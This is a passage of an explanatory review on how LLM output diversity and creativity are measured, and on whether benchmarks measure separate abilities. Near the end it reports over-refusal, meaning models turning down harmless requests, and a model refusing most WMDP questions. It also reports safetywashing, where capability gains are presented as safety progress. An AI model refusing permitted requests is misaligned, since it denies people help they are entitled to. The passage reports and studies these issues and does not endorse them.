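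Self-BLEU measures overlap, so a high value means low diversity. BLEU, a score from machine translation, compares a text with reference texts:

BLEU = *B* × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*_N)^(1/N)

Here *pₙ* is the share of the text's *n*-grams that also occur in the references, and *B* is a penalty for texts that are too short. Self-BLEU scores each answer using the others as references, then averages the scores. N is usually 4, but the table uses 2 because its texts are short.

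| Two answers | Distinct-1 | Distinct-2 | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cat sat / The cat ran | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Time is a river / Time is a thief | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Time is a river / Hours flow like water | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Gravel sonnet eleven purple / Invoice tuba lantern seven | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Both indices score the two versions of the river metaphor as perfectly diverse, but score the river and thief metaphors as repetitive even though they express different ideas. Random words also get a perfect score. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) argues that a reliable index should not reward shuffled or nonsensical words, because people don't think they add diversity. Distinct-2 can reward shuffling, since changing "the cat ran" to "cat ran the" raises it from 3/4 to 4/4.

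Distinct-*n* also depends on the amount of text. Common words recur, so it tends to fall as answers get longer. It falls with more samples as well. A model that always writes "the cat sat" has a distinct-1 of 1 on one sample, 0.5 on two and 0.1 on ten, although its behaviour is the same throughout. A corrected version, expectation-adjusted distinct (EAD), divides the number of different *n*-grams, *N*, by the number expected from the same amount of random text:

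EAD = *N* / (*V* × (1 − (1 − 1/*V*)^*C*))

where *C* is the total number of *n*-grams and *V* the size of the vocabulary. This makes long and short texts easier to compare, but it still counts only words.

### Different meanings

An embedding model extends word vectors to whole texts, so texts with similar meanings usually get vectors that point in similar directions. Their cosine similarity is 1 if the directions are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. For *n* texts with vectors *e*₁ to *eₙ*, the mean pairwise embedding distance is

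*D* = 2 / (*n*(*n* − 1)) × Σ (1 − cos(*eᵢ*, *eⱼ*))

where the sum runs over every pair.

The Vendi Score uses the same similarities to estimate an effective number of different texts. It puts them in an *n*-by-*n* matrix with 1s on the diagonal and divides every entry by *n*. The eigenvalues of the result, λ₁ to λₙ, sum to 1, and each is roughly the share of the set that lies along one independent direction. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

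VS = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

| Three texts | Eigenvalues | Vendi Score |
|---|---|---|
| All identical | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| Two identical, one wholly different | 2/3, 1/3, 0 | 1.89 |
| All wholly different | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 3 |
| Every pair has a similarity of 0.7 | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.89 |

The last row is the realistic one. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that answers expressing different ideas in response to the same prompt typically have a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 in a widely used OpenAI embedding model. Three different metaphors about time could therefore get the same score as two copies of one text and one unrelated text. The scale also depends on the embedding model, so a similarity of 0.8 in one may not mean the same as 0.8 in another.

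Semantic entropy sorts answers into classes instead of measuring distances. Two answers belong to the same class if each entails the other. The probability *P*(*c*) of a class is the sum of the probabilities of its answers, and

*H* = −Σ *P*(*c*) ln *P*(*c*)

Four equally likely wordings of the river metaphor have an entropy of ln 4, or 1.39, if each wording counts separately, but a semantic entropy of 0. If two of them are replaced with thief metaphors, semantic entropy rises to ln 2, or 0.69.

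Farquhar and colleagues introduced semantic entropy in 2024 to detect hallucinations, treating varied answers to a factual question as a sign of uncertainty. *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (Tan, Choy and colleagues, 2026) uses the same measure for the breadth of a model's ideas. Both uses are reasonable, but a model confused by an open-ended request would also score highly, so the paper uses LLM graders to check separately whether the solutions work.

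All these indices depend on the sampling settings. Tan, Choy and colleagues found that semantic entropy rose with temperature in every model family they show results for, so a diversity score describes a model at one temperature. The number of samples matters too, since the Vendi Score of ten answers can't exceed 10.

### How well the indices match human judgement

*Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (Tevet and Berant, 2021) reports an early test of the indices, in which people wrote sets of sentences with either high or low diversity of content. Human ratings separated the two kinds of set, but distinct-*n* did not. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, embedding similarity was the best automatic measure of content diversity but did less well than human raters. It also did worse on sets where diversity of wording didn't indicate diversity of content,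 so its success depended partly on differences in wording.

Tan, Choy and colleagues ran a more recent comparison on 50 problems that call for unusual uses of everyday objects. Three people judged which of two models had the broader range of ideas. Semantic entropy agreed best with the majority judgment (a kappa of 0.56), followed by cosine similarity (0.49), distinct-1 (0.37), self-BLEU (0.35) and distinct-2 (0.34). The comparison covered only three models, so semantic entropy's lead over cosine similarity could easily be chance. The word-based indices scored lower, which fits the earlier result.

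Researchers still have no standard diversity index, partly because human ratings are expensive and, as Tevet and Berant found, people often confuse variety with quality. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* therefore collects ratings from an LLM and checks them against human ones. Schaeffer and colleagues consider it circular to have LLMs rate the similarity of LLM output, since LLM graders tend to prefer text like their own. They want researchers to collect human judgements on answers to real users' prompts and test every candidate index against those judgements.

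### Answers that are worth having

In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) count two answers as distinct if someone who has seen one would benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot and different names count as one answer. They labelled 1,100 pairs of answers this way and trained a classifier on 1,000 of them. They report its accuracy on the other 100 as 79% in the main text and 71% in the appendix. The classifier sorts a model's *k* answers into classes, and the number of classes is the model's count of distinct answers.

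A second score, utility, also takes quality into account:

*U* = (1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*^*k*) × Σ *p*^(*i* − 1) × *newᵢ* × *uᵢ*

Here *newᵢ* is 1 if answer *i* belongs to a class that hasn't come up before and 0 otherwise, and *uᵢ* is its quality from 1 to 10, scored with a preference model. The researchers assume that a user asks for another answer with probability *p* = 0.8, so later answers count for less. A model that gives the same perfect answer ten times scores 2.24.

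One study tested 20 models on 1,100 prompts, 1,000 of them from real conversations with ChatGPT, and sampled ten answers to each prompt at a temperature of 1.

| Model | Distinct answers out of 10 | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.20 | 3.39 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |

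Claude 3.5 Sonnet's utility is barely above that of the model with one perfect answer. Smaller models usually gave a greater number of distinct answers than larger ones in the same family. But the smallest Llama had the most distinct answers and a lower utility than the largest Llama, which suggests that many of its answers were different without being good. The classifier's errors add uncertainty, especially for repetitive models, because wrongly labeling one answer as different creates a new class.

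For a human comparison, eight of the researchers each answered 100 of the prompts. Their names for a dappled-grey filly included Jumpy, Oolong and Greg, while three of the five GPT-4o answers they print are "Silvermist" or "Silver Mist". The researchers expect that a more mixed group of people would give even more varied answers. However, this compares eight people with eight answers from one model. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues point out that one person asked repeatedly for the best car of 2023 would probably keep naming the same car.

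### One metaphor from many models

Eight different models might be a fairer comparison for eight people. If one model always compared time to a river and another always compared it to a thief, they would produce two ideas together, though neither would vary its own answers. Two models that each alternated between river and thief would also produce two ideas. An index calculated from the combined answers can't distinguish these cases, so evaluators need to measure variety within each model and across models separately.

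Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, measured how similar language models' answers were to 100 open-ended requests from real users. Their main results cover 25 models, each answering every request 50 times at a temperature of 1. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to a request was above 0.8. The average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models produced the same motto word for word, although that is less surprising for models from one company.

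They also pooled the 1,250 answers to each request and picked out the 50 most alike, which came from about eight different models on average. If every model had its own distinctive answers, all 50 would come from one model. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that 50 answers drawn at random would come from about 22 models, so eight is some way from both.

Schaeffer and colleagues object mainly to the baseline, which is random pairs of answers to different requests. Those pairs have a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2, which makes 0.8 look extraordinary, but they don't share a topic. Among answers to the same request that express different ideas, 20% to 32% of pairs already exceed 0.8, depending on how the ideas are identified. In one of Jiang and colleagues' tests, which used a sampling method meant to increase variety, 61.2% of pairs exceeded 0.8. Much of the similarity therefore comes from answering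 the same request, but the models' answers still exceed 0.8 two to three times as often as answers that express different ideas. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* describes the random pairs as only a reference for the scale.

Its best-known example is the prompt "write a metaphor about time". Jiang and colleagues plotted the answers of 25 models in two dimensions and saw two groups, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues had an LLM label the comparisons in 2,150 answers from 43 of the original study's models. The river appeared in 90.2% of the answers and weaving in 3.3%. The river appeared in 80.5% of 750 answers from 15 mostly newer models.

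These labels refute the description of two groups, but they show even more uniformity, since nine answers in ten use the same metaphor. Time was also among the least varied of the 12 topics Schaeffer and colleagues tried. The biggest gap in the evidence is that nobody has measured how often people would choose the river, which is a very old metaphor. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but abandoned the results because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

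### Where training removes variety

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, traced the loss of variety through the training of Olmo 3, a model family whose developers release the intermediate versions. They sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks. The Think and Instruct models both first go through supervised fine-tuning, in which they imitate example responses. Next comes direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains them on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, and then reinforcement learning. The table gives each stage's effect on mean embedding distance, as a percentage of the distance for the base model, which has had none of this training.

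| | Fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

Preference training clearly reduced the Instruct model's variety, but imitation training reduced variety more in both the Instruct and Think models. Karouzos and colleagues think the training examples matter more than the method. The Think model learned from the reasoning of only two other models, while the Instruct model's examples came from a wider range of sources. Models trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model kept 93% of its variety.

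Word-based indices would not have detected the loss of diversity in Think's stories. Between the base model and the final version, EAD rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20, meaning that the stories became more similar even as their wording became more varied. An LLM grader still preferred the final model's stories more than 97% of the time.

Some of the lost variety was mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues looked only at correct answers, about 83% of the loss remained on a test of following instructions but only 38% on a set of programming problems. A model's answers become less diverse when it stops making several different errors, but that is an improvement.

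Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, found the same two steps in Tülu 3, a model with 70 billion parameters. Its diversity at continuing poems was 45.4% before this training, 20.8% after fine-tuning and 10.8% after DPO. They blame part of the second drop on typicality bias, a tendency of raters to prefer familiar text. They model a response's reward as

*r* = *r*_true + α log π_ref + ε

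where *r*_true is its real quality, π_ref the probability the base model gives it and ε noise. If α is above zero, raters reward text merely for being predictable. Optimising this reward, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the base model, raises the base model's probabilities to the power γ = 1 + α/β when several responses are equally good. Suppose the base model would tell one of two equally funny jokes 60% of the time. With γ = 2 the figure becomes 69%, and with γ = 5 it becomes 88%.

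The estimate of α comes from 6,874 pairs of responses that raters had judged equally correct. The more predictable response in a pair tended to get a higher rating for helpfulness, with α at 0.57 or 0.65 depending on the base model. This is good evidence that raters favour predictable text, but some of the apparent bias could be a preference for clearer writing, since equally correct responses can still differ in clarity and the clearer one may also be more predictable.

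### Asking for several answers

Zhang, Yu and colleagues propose Verbalized Sampling as a remedy. The user asks for, say, five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, instead of one joke. They argue that the typical reply to such a request is a list that reflects the range the base model learned. In creative writing, the method raised embedding diversity to between 1.6 and 2.1 times that of an ordinary prompt. People also rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

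| | One at a time | Five at once | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all the improvement came from asking for five at once. Asking for probabilities as well seems to have mattered more for poems and stories. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that it helped little on simple questions with many valid answers. When GPT-4o could give up to 100 answers, a plain request for all of them covered 92.8% of the possibilities, while the original Verbalized Sampling prompt covered 77.6%. But the original prompt puts its instructions in the system prompt, and a plain request placed there covered only 76.3%, so the placement evidently made more difference than the probabilities.

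In *NoveltyBench*, telling models to be original barely increased the variety of their answers. Asking for a different answer while keeping the earlier ones in the conversation brought three models' variety roughly level with that of the human writers.

Rewording the prompt can also raise an index without clearly adding ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery. Effective rank, an index similar to the Vendi Score, rose from 43.7 to 120.2 for the combined answers of 15 models. The effective number of ideas, based on an LLM's labels, rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, an increase that could be due to chance. The most common idea became less dominant, but the LLM also failed to classify many more of the answers.

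A list of different answers helps one user more than it helps a population. Suppose six users each ask for five jokes and all get the same list. Each user has five different jokes to choose from, but if they all choose the first, they all tell the same joke. Zhang, Yu and colleagues calculated diversity over 30 answers per prompt, produced five at a time. Six identical lists of five jokes would still score 83% as high as 30 different jokes, because only 75 of the 435 possible pairs would match. To measure variety across users, evaluators would have to draw one answer from each list and compare only those.

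## Whether varied output is creative output

Psychologists usually define creativity as originality and usefulness or, for something like a poem, originality and appropriateness. In a 2012 paper, Mark Runco and Garrett Jaeger traced this "standard definition" to the 1950s. *Analyzing Ambiguity in the Standard Definition of Creativity* describes it as relatively widely accepted, although researchers in the field still disagree about exactly what they are studying.

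A diversity index does not fully measure either half of the definition, originality or quality. It compares a model's outputs with one another, whereas originality depends on what already exists. A model that writes "time is a river", "time is a thief" and "time is money" has produced three different metaphors, none of them original. The index also does not account for quality, so random words can get a perfect distinct-*n* score.

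### Naming unrelated words

Some researchers therefore use tests that psychologists designed for people. In the Divergent Association Task (DAT), which Olson and colleagues published in 2021, the test-taker names ten nouns as different from one another as possible. The score is the mean pairwise distance between the vectors of the first seven valid nouns, multiplied by 100.

The Divergent Association Task (DAT) measures how far apart in meaning the words within one answer are, while a diversity index usually compares several answers. On the DAT, "cat, dog, hamster" would score low and "hammer, justice, volcano" would score high.

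*Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues, 2026) reports average scores of 78.4 for people and 81.1 for language models. Earlier papers had used such scores to claim that models are either more or less creative than people. But a simple program that picks words by the semantic distances between them scored 94.1. *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle, 2026) found that no family of models, at any temperature, outscored nouns drawn at random from a dictionary database. Most families also scored higher when prompted to maximise their DAT score, which suggests that the test was in their training data.

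These results don't show that the DAT is invalid for people. A person can't calculate with word vectors or pick nouns at random from a dictionary, so they have to search their memory, where one word tends to call up related ones. A high score is therefore some evidence that the person can get past obvious associations. A language model might get the same score from a memorised list of unrelated words.

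Even in people, the evidence is modest. Schapiro and colleagues report that DAT scores correlate 0.32 to 0.51 with scores on an older test, the Alternative Uses Task. Alternative Uses Task scores correlate only about 0.17 to 0.22 with the creative achievements people report. Since none of this applies to models, they compared 55 models' test scores with results on seven benchmarks of creative work.

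DAT scores correlated 0.49, 0.76 and 0.61 with three benchmarks of creative writing. The correlations stayed significant (0.39, 0.53 and 0.68) after the researchers removed the part of the writing scores that a test of general ability could predict. However, LLMs grade two of the three benchmarks, so the DAT may partly predict what LLMs rate highly.

DAT scores did not significantly predict how varied a model's answers to open-ended requests were. Their correlations with two benchmarks of variety were 0.30 and 0.06, though a weak relation could easily go unnoticed with so few models. A model can give a wide-ranging answer and then repeat almost the same one every time. GPT-5.4 had the highest DAT score, yet it named "quasar" in 39 of its 40 answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 named "justice" in all 40, even at a temperature of 2. The instruction-tuned versions of five base models had a higher average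 DAT score than the base models (81.4 versus 77.4) but used fewer different words in 40 answers (97 versus 296).

Nakajima and colleagues propose a version of the DAT that rules out random nouns by requiring each of the ten words to relate to a cue as well as differ from the others. For the cue "unity", Gemini 2.0 Flash's answer included "fragmentation", "harmony" and "coalition". Smaller models often scored as the most creative on this version, while more advanced ones stayed closer to the cue and varied less. However, relating to a cue word is a very limited kind of usefulness, because a list of nouns doesn't solve a problem.

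### Uses for a brick

In the Alternative Uses Task, people have a limited time to think of as many uses as they can for a common object such as a brick. Tests in this tradition, including the Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking, score answers on fluency (how many ideas), flexibility (how many kinds of idea), originality and elaboration (how much detail).

Fluency (the number of ideas) and elaboration (the amount of detail) are poor measures of a language model's creativity. Tan, Choy and colleagues point out that anyone can get more ideas by sampling more answers, and more detail by asking for it. *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards* (2026) avoids the problem with fluency by having an LLM grader mark exactly five uses of an object for creativity and coherence.

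Originality scores are harder to defend. An unusual use for a brick is good evidence of originality in a person who has never taken the test, but a model may have read published answers, including the ones that raters found most original, and could earn the same score by repeating them. When Stevenson and colleagues gave the task to GPT-3 in 2022, people still did better. But Wadhwa, Singha Roy and colleagues (2026) describe both this task and the DAT as comparatively easy for language models, and say that the standard items often appear in training data. Evaluators could reduce this problem by choosing objects that no published test has used, but they would still have to check whether each idea was new.

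### Varied ideas and workable ones

Tan, Choy and colleagues score variety and usefulness separately, calling them divergent and convergent creativity. They gave models 300 problems in each of three areas: unusual uses of everyday objects, research ideas, and stories with a given first and last sentence. At each step of a solution, the model wrote ten possible continuations. The researchers then calculated the continuations' semantic entropy, which measures how many different ideas they contain. The model continued with its most probable next step until the solution was complete.

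Three LLM agents judged the finished solution on criteria such as feasibility and safety. Each agent stored its notes in a database and retrieved only the relevant ones on its turn, which cut the text the agents processed by about 63% compared with rereading the whole discussion.

The judge agreed with the majority of human annotators 84.7% of the time on a sample of 50 everyday-object problems and 83.0% of the time on 50 stories. Individual annotators agreed with the majority 80.0–84.7% of the time on the problems and 74.7–87.0% of the time on the stories. The comparison slightly favours the annotators, because each annotator's own vote counted towards the majority. Nobody checked the judge on research ideas, because that would have required specialists.

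The table gives some of the results for everyday objects, with the convergent score on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Semantic entropy | Convergent score |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 2.19 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.13 | 0.27 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.08 | 0.51 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.02 | 0.42 |
| GPT-4o | 2.08 | 0.63 |

Larger and newer models produced more workable solutions but no greater variety of ideas. Tan, Choy and colleagues suggest that training rewards correct solutions and does little to widen exploration. The judge they validated runs on GPT-4o, which ranked first in this area. But Qwen3 32B beat GPT-4o in the other two areas, so the judge isn't simply biased towards its own model.

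The flat entropy scores are harder to interpret. If the researchers used natural logarithms, as is usual, the entropy of ten continuations can't exceed ln 10, or 2.30. Every model in the table is close to that limit, so a better model could score only slightly higher. The program that sorted continuations into ideas agreed with people on only 78.1% of test pairs. If it often counted rewordings as new ideas, that would push all the scores towards the limit.

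Semantic entropy is also only a moderate guide to originality. Its correlation with the novelty of the finished solutions, as ranked by an LLM, ranged from 0.23 to 0.48 depending on the model and the task. The LLM's rankings agreed well with human rankings on 30 solutions (0.80).

### Paths between concepts

Wadhwa and colleagues built a test called CREATE to measure quality and variety together. Each of its 931 questions asks for as many connections as possible between two things. One question asks what connects the racing driver Sebastian Vettel with someone who has been a partner of Kelly Piquet. One possible connection is that Vettel drove for Toro Rosso, as did Max Verstappen, who is Piquet's partner.

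An LLM grader checks whether each link in a path is true and scores its specificity from 1 to 5. A link gets 5 if no more than ten people or things could take either place in it and 1 if thousands could, so sharing a team counts for more than sharing a nationality. A path is only as good as its weakest link, and one false link reduces its score to zero. The total for a set of paths, which Wadhwa and colleagues call creative utility, adapts the utility score from *NoveltyBench*:

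*s* = Σ γ^(*i* − 1) × *fᵢ* × *dᵢ*

where *fᵢ* is the score of path *i* and *dᵢ* its distance, from 0 to 1, from the most similar path already counted. The first path has a distance of 1. The constant γ discounts later paths, as *p* does in *NoveltyBench*. With γ = 0.9, two unrelated paths scoring 4 and 3 have a total of 4 + 0.9 × 3, or 6.7. If the second path merely rewords the first, the total stays at about 4.

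The parts of the score match human judgments better than the whole score does. Specificity correlated 0.67 with the average ratings of two of the researchers, and the grader's balanced accuracy on factual links was 85.9%. Creative utility, the whole score, correlated 0.55 with ratings of overall creativity averaged in the same way. The raters' rubric, much like the formula, rewarded paths through different subjects, so raters with a different idea of creativity might agree less with the score.

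The grader rejected about 23% of true links, and its errors commonly involved obscure people or things. A model may therefore get no credit for finding a little-known connection, which is presumably what a creativity test should reward. Still, scoring the parts separately gives more consistent results than asking for a single verdict. When Wadhwa and colleagues compared three LLM graders, agreement (where 1 is perfect) was 0.76 for creative utility and 0.31 for direct ratings of creativity.

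GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best on CREATE. Gemini 3.1 Pro did worst, partly because it tended to avoid connections that might be false, so the score depends on how readily a model offers uncertain connections as well as on its ability to make associations. More reasoning helped GPT-5 mini considerably but barely helped gpt-oss-120b. CREATE also rewards true connections whether or not they are new, so it tests broad memory search better than it tests originality.

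### What expert readers think of the stories

Experts can judge originality against everything they have read, which no index can do. In *Art or Artifice?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues (2023) worked with eight writing experts to turn the four Torrance dimensions into the Torrance Test of Creative Writing, a set of 14 yes-or-no questions about a short story. Ten other experts then applied the test to 12 stories by professional authors and 36 by ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3, with three experts judging each story.

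The professionals' stories passed 84.7% of the tests on average. Stories by Claude, the best of the three models, passed 30%, and ChatGPT's passed 9%. The experts agreed only moderately on individual tests (a kappa of 0.41) but much more closely on how many tests a story passed (a correlation of 0.69). These models are three years old, so the gap may be very different now. When the same three models applied the tests, their verdicts barely correlated with the experts'. Newer models may grade better, but an evaluator should check one against experts before using it to grade creative writing.

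### Research ideas before and after the work

Expert ratings can also mislead, particularly for ideas that nobody has tried. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) had 49 natural language processing researchers each write a research proposal, and had a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet write proposals on the same topics. An LLM rewrote all the proposals in one style to hide their origin. In blind reviews by 79 researchers, the AI proposals scored significantly higher for novelty than the human ones.

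The system generated 4,000 rough ideas per topic, but only about 5% remained after the researchers removed near-duplicates. That output would have scored very low on a diversity index, yet experts judged the ideas selected from it to be more novel than ideas written by their colleagues.

To test whether the ideas were good, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) paid 43 researchers to carry out 24 of the AI ideas and 19 of the human ones in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*. Each researcher received a random idea within their preferred topics, could change only the details of the experiments, and spent 103 hours on average. Other experts then reviewed the resulting papers and code without knowing where the ideas came from. The table gives average scores out of 10.

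| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. It is less certain that the human ideas finished ahead. Their lead is significant on most measures when each review counts separately, but reviews of the same project aren't independent, and none of the differences is significant when each idea gets a single score. It is safer to conclude only that the AI ideas lost their advantage.

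The fall in effectiveness scores is easy to understand, since reviewers could now see the results. The fall in novelty scores is more surprising because the central method hadn't changed. Reviewers may have found it easier to recognise a familiar method once they could read the code and the experiments. Scores given before the ideas were carried out mostly correlated only weakly with those given afterwards, so even an expert's opinion of a proposal is a poor substitute for trying it. Newer models might propose ideas that hold up better, but evaluators would need to carry them out to know.

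### Better stories that resemble one another

A diversity index is the right tool for measuring changes in a whole group's work. In an experiment that Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser published in 2024, about 300 people wrote very short stories, some with access to story ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the stories with AI ideas as more creative on average, and the less creative writers gained most. But these stories resembled one another more than the stories people wrote alone.

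Vishakh Padmakumar and He He found a similar loss of variety in essays that people wrote with InstructGPT, a model trained on human feedback, but not in essays written with the base model GPT-3. This fits the evidence that training after the base stage narrows the range of a model's output. However, the stories written with GPT-4's ideas could also be alike because many writers consulted the same source.

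### Answers that need to be found only once

One new solution to an open mathematical problem is enough to show creativity. Si and colleagues cite AlphaEvolve, a system by Novikov and colleagues that found new algorithms for multiplying matrices. One algorithm multiplies two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 algorithm needs. Mathematicians can check that the new algorithm works and compare it with published ones, which tests both parts of the standard definition of creativity, effectiveness and originality.

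A model that gave this algorithm in reply to every request would get the lowest possible score on every diversity index. But AlphaEvolve needed variety to find it, because the system writes many different programs, tests them and builds on the best. A diversity index calculated from those programs might help AlphaEvolve's developers see whether the search had stalled, but it couldn't be used to identify which program was the discovery.

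## Whether the scores measure separate abilities

Scores for knowledge, reasoning, abstraction, value alignment and creativity may reflect the same thing despite their different names. A discriminant check tests whether two knowledge tests rank models more alike than a knowledge test and a reasoning test do. If they don't, a developer who reports both a knowledge score and a reasoning score may be reporting two measurements of the same ability.

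### What separate abilities would look like

Researchers usually compare rankings with Spearman's correlation. It is 1 if two tests put the models in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other. Suppose they follow Campbell and Fiske's multitrait-multimethod design and test both knowledge and reasoning in two ways, with multiple-choice questions and with written answers marked by an LLM. The table gives made-up correlations for three possible outcomes.

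| Pair of tests | Ability matters most | Format matters most | One general ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same ability, different format | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Different ability, same format | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Different ability, different format | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

Only the first outcome justifies calling the scores "knowledge" and "reasoning". The second is a method effect, and in the third the two names imply a distinction that isn't in the data.

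### Knowledge and reasoning in 53 models

In September 2026, Meera Desai and colleagues applied this idea to existing benchmarks in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by what their creators said they measured. Seventeen covered abilities such as knowledge, reasoning and comprehension, and 39 covered safety topics such as bias, privacy and refusing harmful requests.

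The analysis covered 48 benchmarks and excluded eight others. Four of the eight no longer separated the best models from the middling ones, and the other four tested whether models followed an answer format more than they tested ability. In bAbI, one of those last four, the instructions were to reply with a single word, but 52 of the 1,000 questions needed two words, such as "west north" for the route from an office to a garden. Forty-seven of the models scored zero on those questions.

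Excluding summarisation, the average correlation between ability benchmarks was the same within groups as between groups, to two decimal places. A knowledge test therefore predicted a model's rank on a reasoning test about as well as another knowledge test did.

Desai and colleagues also looked at answers to individual questions, using a standard formula from test theory:

P(model *m* answers question *i* correctly) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*θₘ* − *bᵢ*)))

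where *θₘ* is the model's ability and *bᵢ* the question's difficulty. For each pair of benchmarks, they fitted the formula once with a single ability per model and once with a separate ability for each benchmark, then predicted answers they had held back. They measured accuracy by the chance that a correct answer gets a higher predicted probability than a wrong one. Separate abilities raised this chance by 0.011 on average for a knowledge test paired with a reasoning test, by 0.016 for two reasoning tests and by 0.002 for two knowledge tests. The knowledge tests do seem to belong together, but the reasoning tests differ from one another at least as much as they differ from the knowledge tests.

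The choice of tests may explain part of this. Four of the five knowledge tests are multiple-choice, and one of them, MedQA, uses medical exam questions that also require clinical judgement. On multiple-choice reasoning tests, models could write at most five tokens, so most of them could not work through a problem before answering. Knowledge and reasoning might have been easier to tell apart with a test of obscure birth dates and a test that allowed a long chain of thought.

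Desai and colleagues repeated their main analyses separately on models released before October 2024 and on later ones. Eight of the nine findings held in both groups, so old or weak models don't account for the result. The ninth kept its direction but was less certain with fewer models.

### Safety scores and safetywashing

Safety benchmarks had the opposite problem, in that two tests of refusal, or two tests of bias, often ranked the models quite differently. Some correlations between tests of the same property were near or below zero. The tests can still be good, because "bias" can mean stereotyped guesses about strangers or unequal decisions about loan applicants, and a model may do one without the other. But a score from one such test isn't enough to support a general claim that a model is unbiased.

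Some safety scores also correlate with general ability. In 2024, Richard Ren and colleagues found in *Safetywashing* that models' rankings on many safety benchmarks correlated strongly with a general capability score. The title refers to misrepresenting capability gains as safety progress. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with ability benchmarks than with benchmarks of other safety topics, though the average difference in correlation was only 0.04.

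More capable models tended to do worse on the privacy and unsafe-behaviour tests. One of these tests, WMDP, asks multiple-choice questions about biological, chemical and computer weapons, so a model that knows more science looks more dangerous. WMDP counts refusals as wrong answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of the 1,000 questions, so its score can't show how much of this material the model knows.

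Refusal and over-refusal (turning down harmless requests) did behave as their designers expected. Models that did well on one tended to do badly on the other, with an average correlation of −0.42. Using separate abilities to predict individual answers also helped more for this pair than for any other, by 0.062. Desai and colleagues interpret this as evidence of two distinct concepts, but a single tendency to refuse would also produce a negative correlation. Their one-ability formula can't represent two scores that move in opposite directions. They reversed the privacy and unsafe-behaviour scores to avoid this problem but don't mention doing so for over-refusal, so the 0.062 may partly result from the formula's limitation.

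### The effect of a shared format

Desai and colleagues then asked whether a shared concept or a shared format better predicts how similarly two benchmarks rank models. They used the tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, and distinguished three formats: multiple choice, free answers marked by exact match, and free answers marked by an LLM. In a regression with both predictors, the coefficient was 0.275 for sharing a format and 0.138 for sharing a concept. When they reduced the formats to two, marked by an LLM or not, the format coefficient rose to 0.526 and the concept coefficient fell to about zero.

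The second regression is weaker evidence than it looks. All but one of the refusal tests use an LLM grader, and none of the reasoning or comprehension tests do, so the regression can't properly separate the effect of format from the difference between refusal and ability. The three-format version has the same weakness to a lesser degree. Separating the two depends mostly on a single refusal test with multiple-choice answers, from a set called SG-Bench. That test ranked models more like other multiple-choice tests than like other refusal tests, but choosing between two options is also a different task from refusing a request.

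The bias tests give clearer evidence of a method effect. Several of them score gender and race separately. If these scores measured gender bias and racial bias, one test's gender score should correlate more strongly with another test's gender score than with its own race score. Instead, correlations between scores from the same test were on average 0.72 higher than correlations between different tests' scores for the same type of bias.

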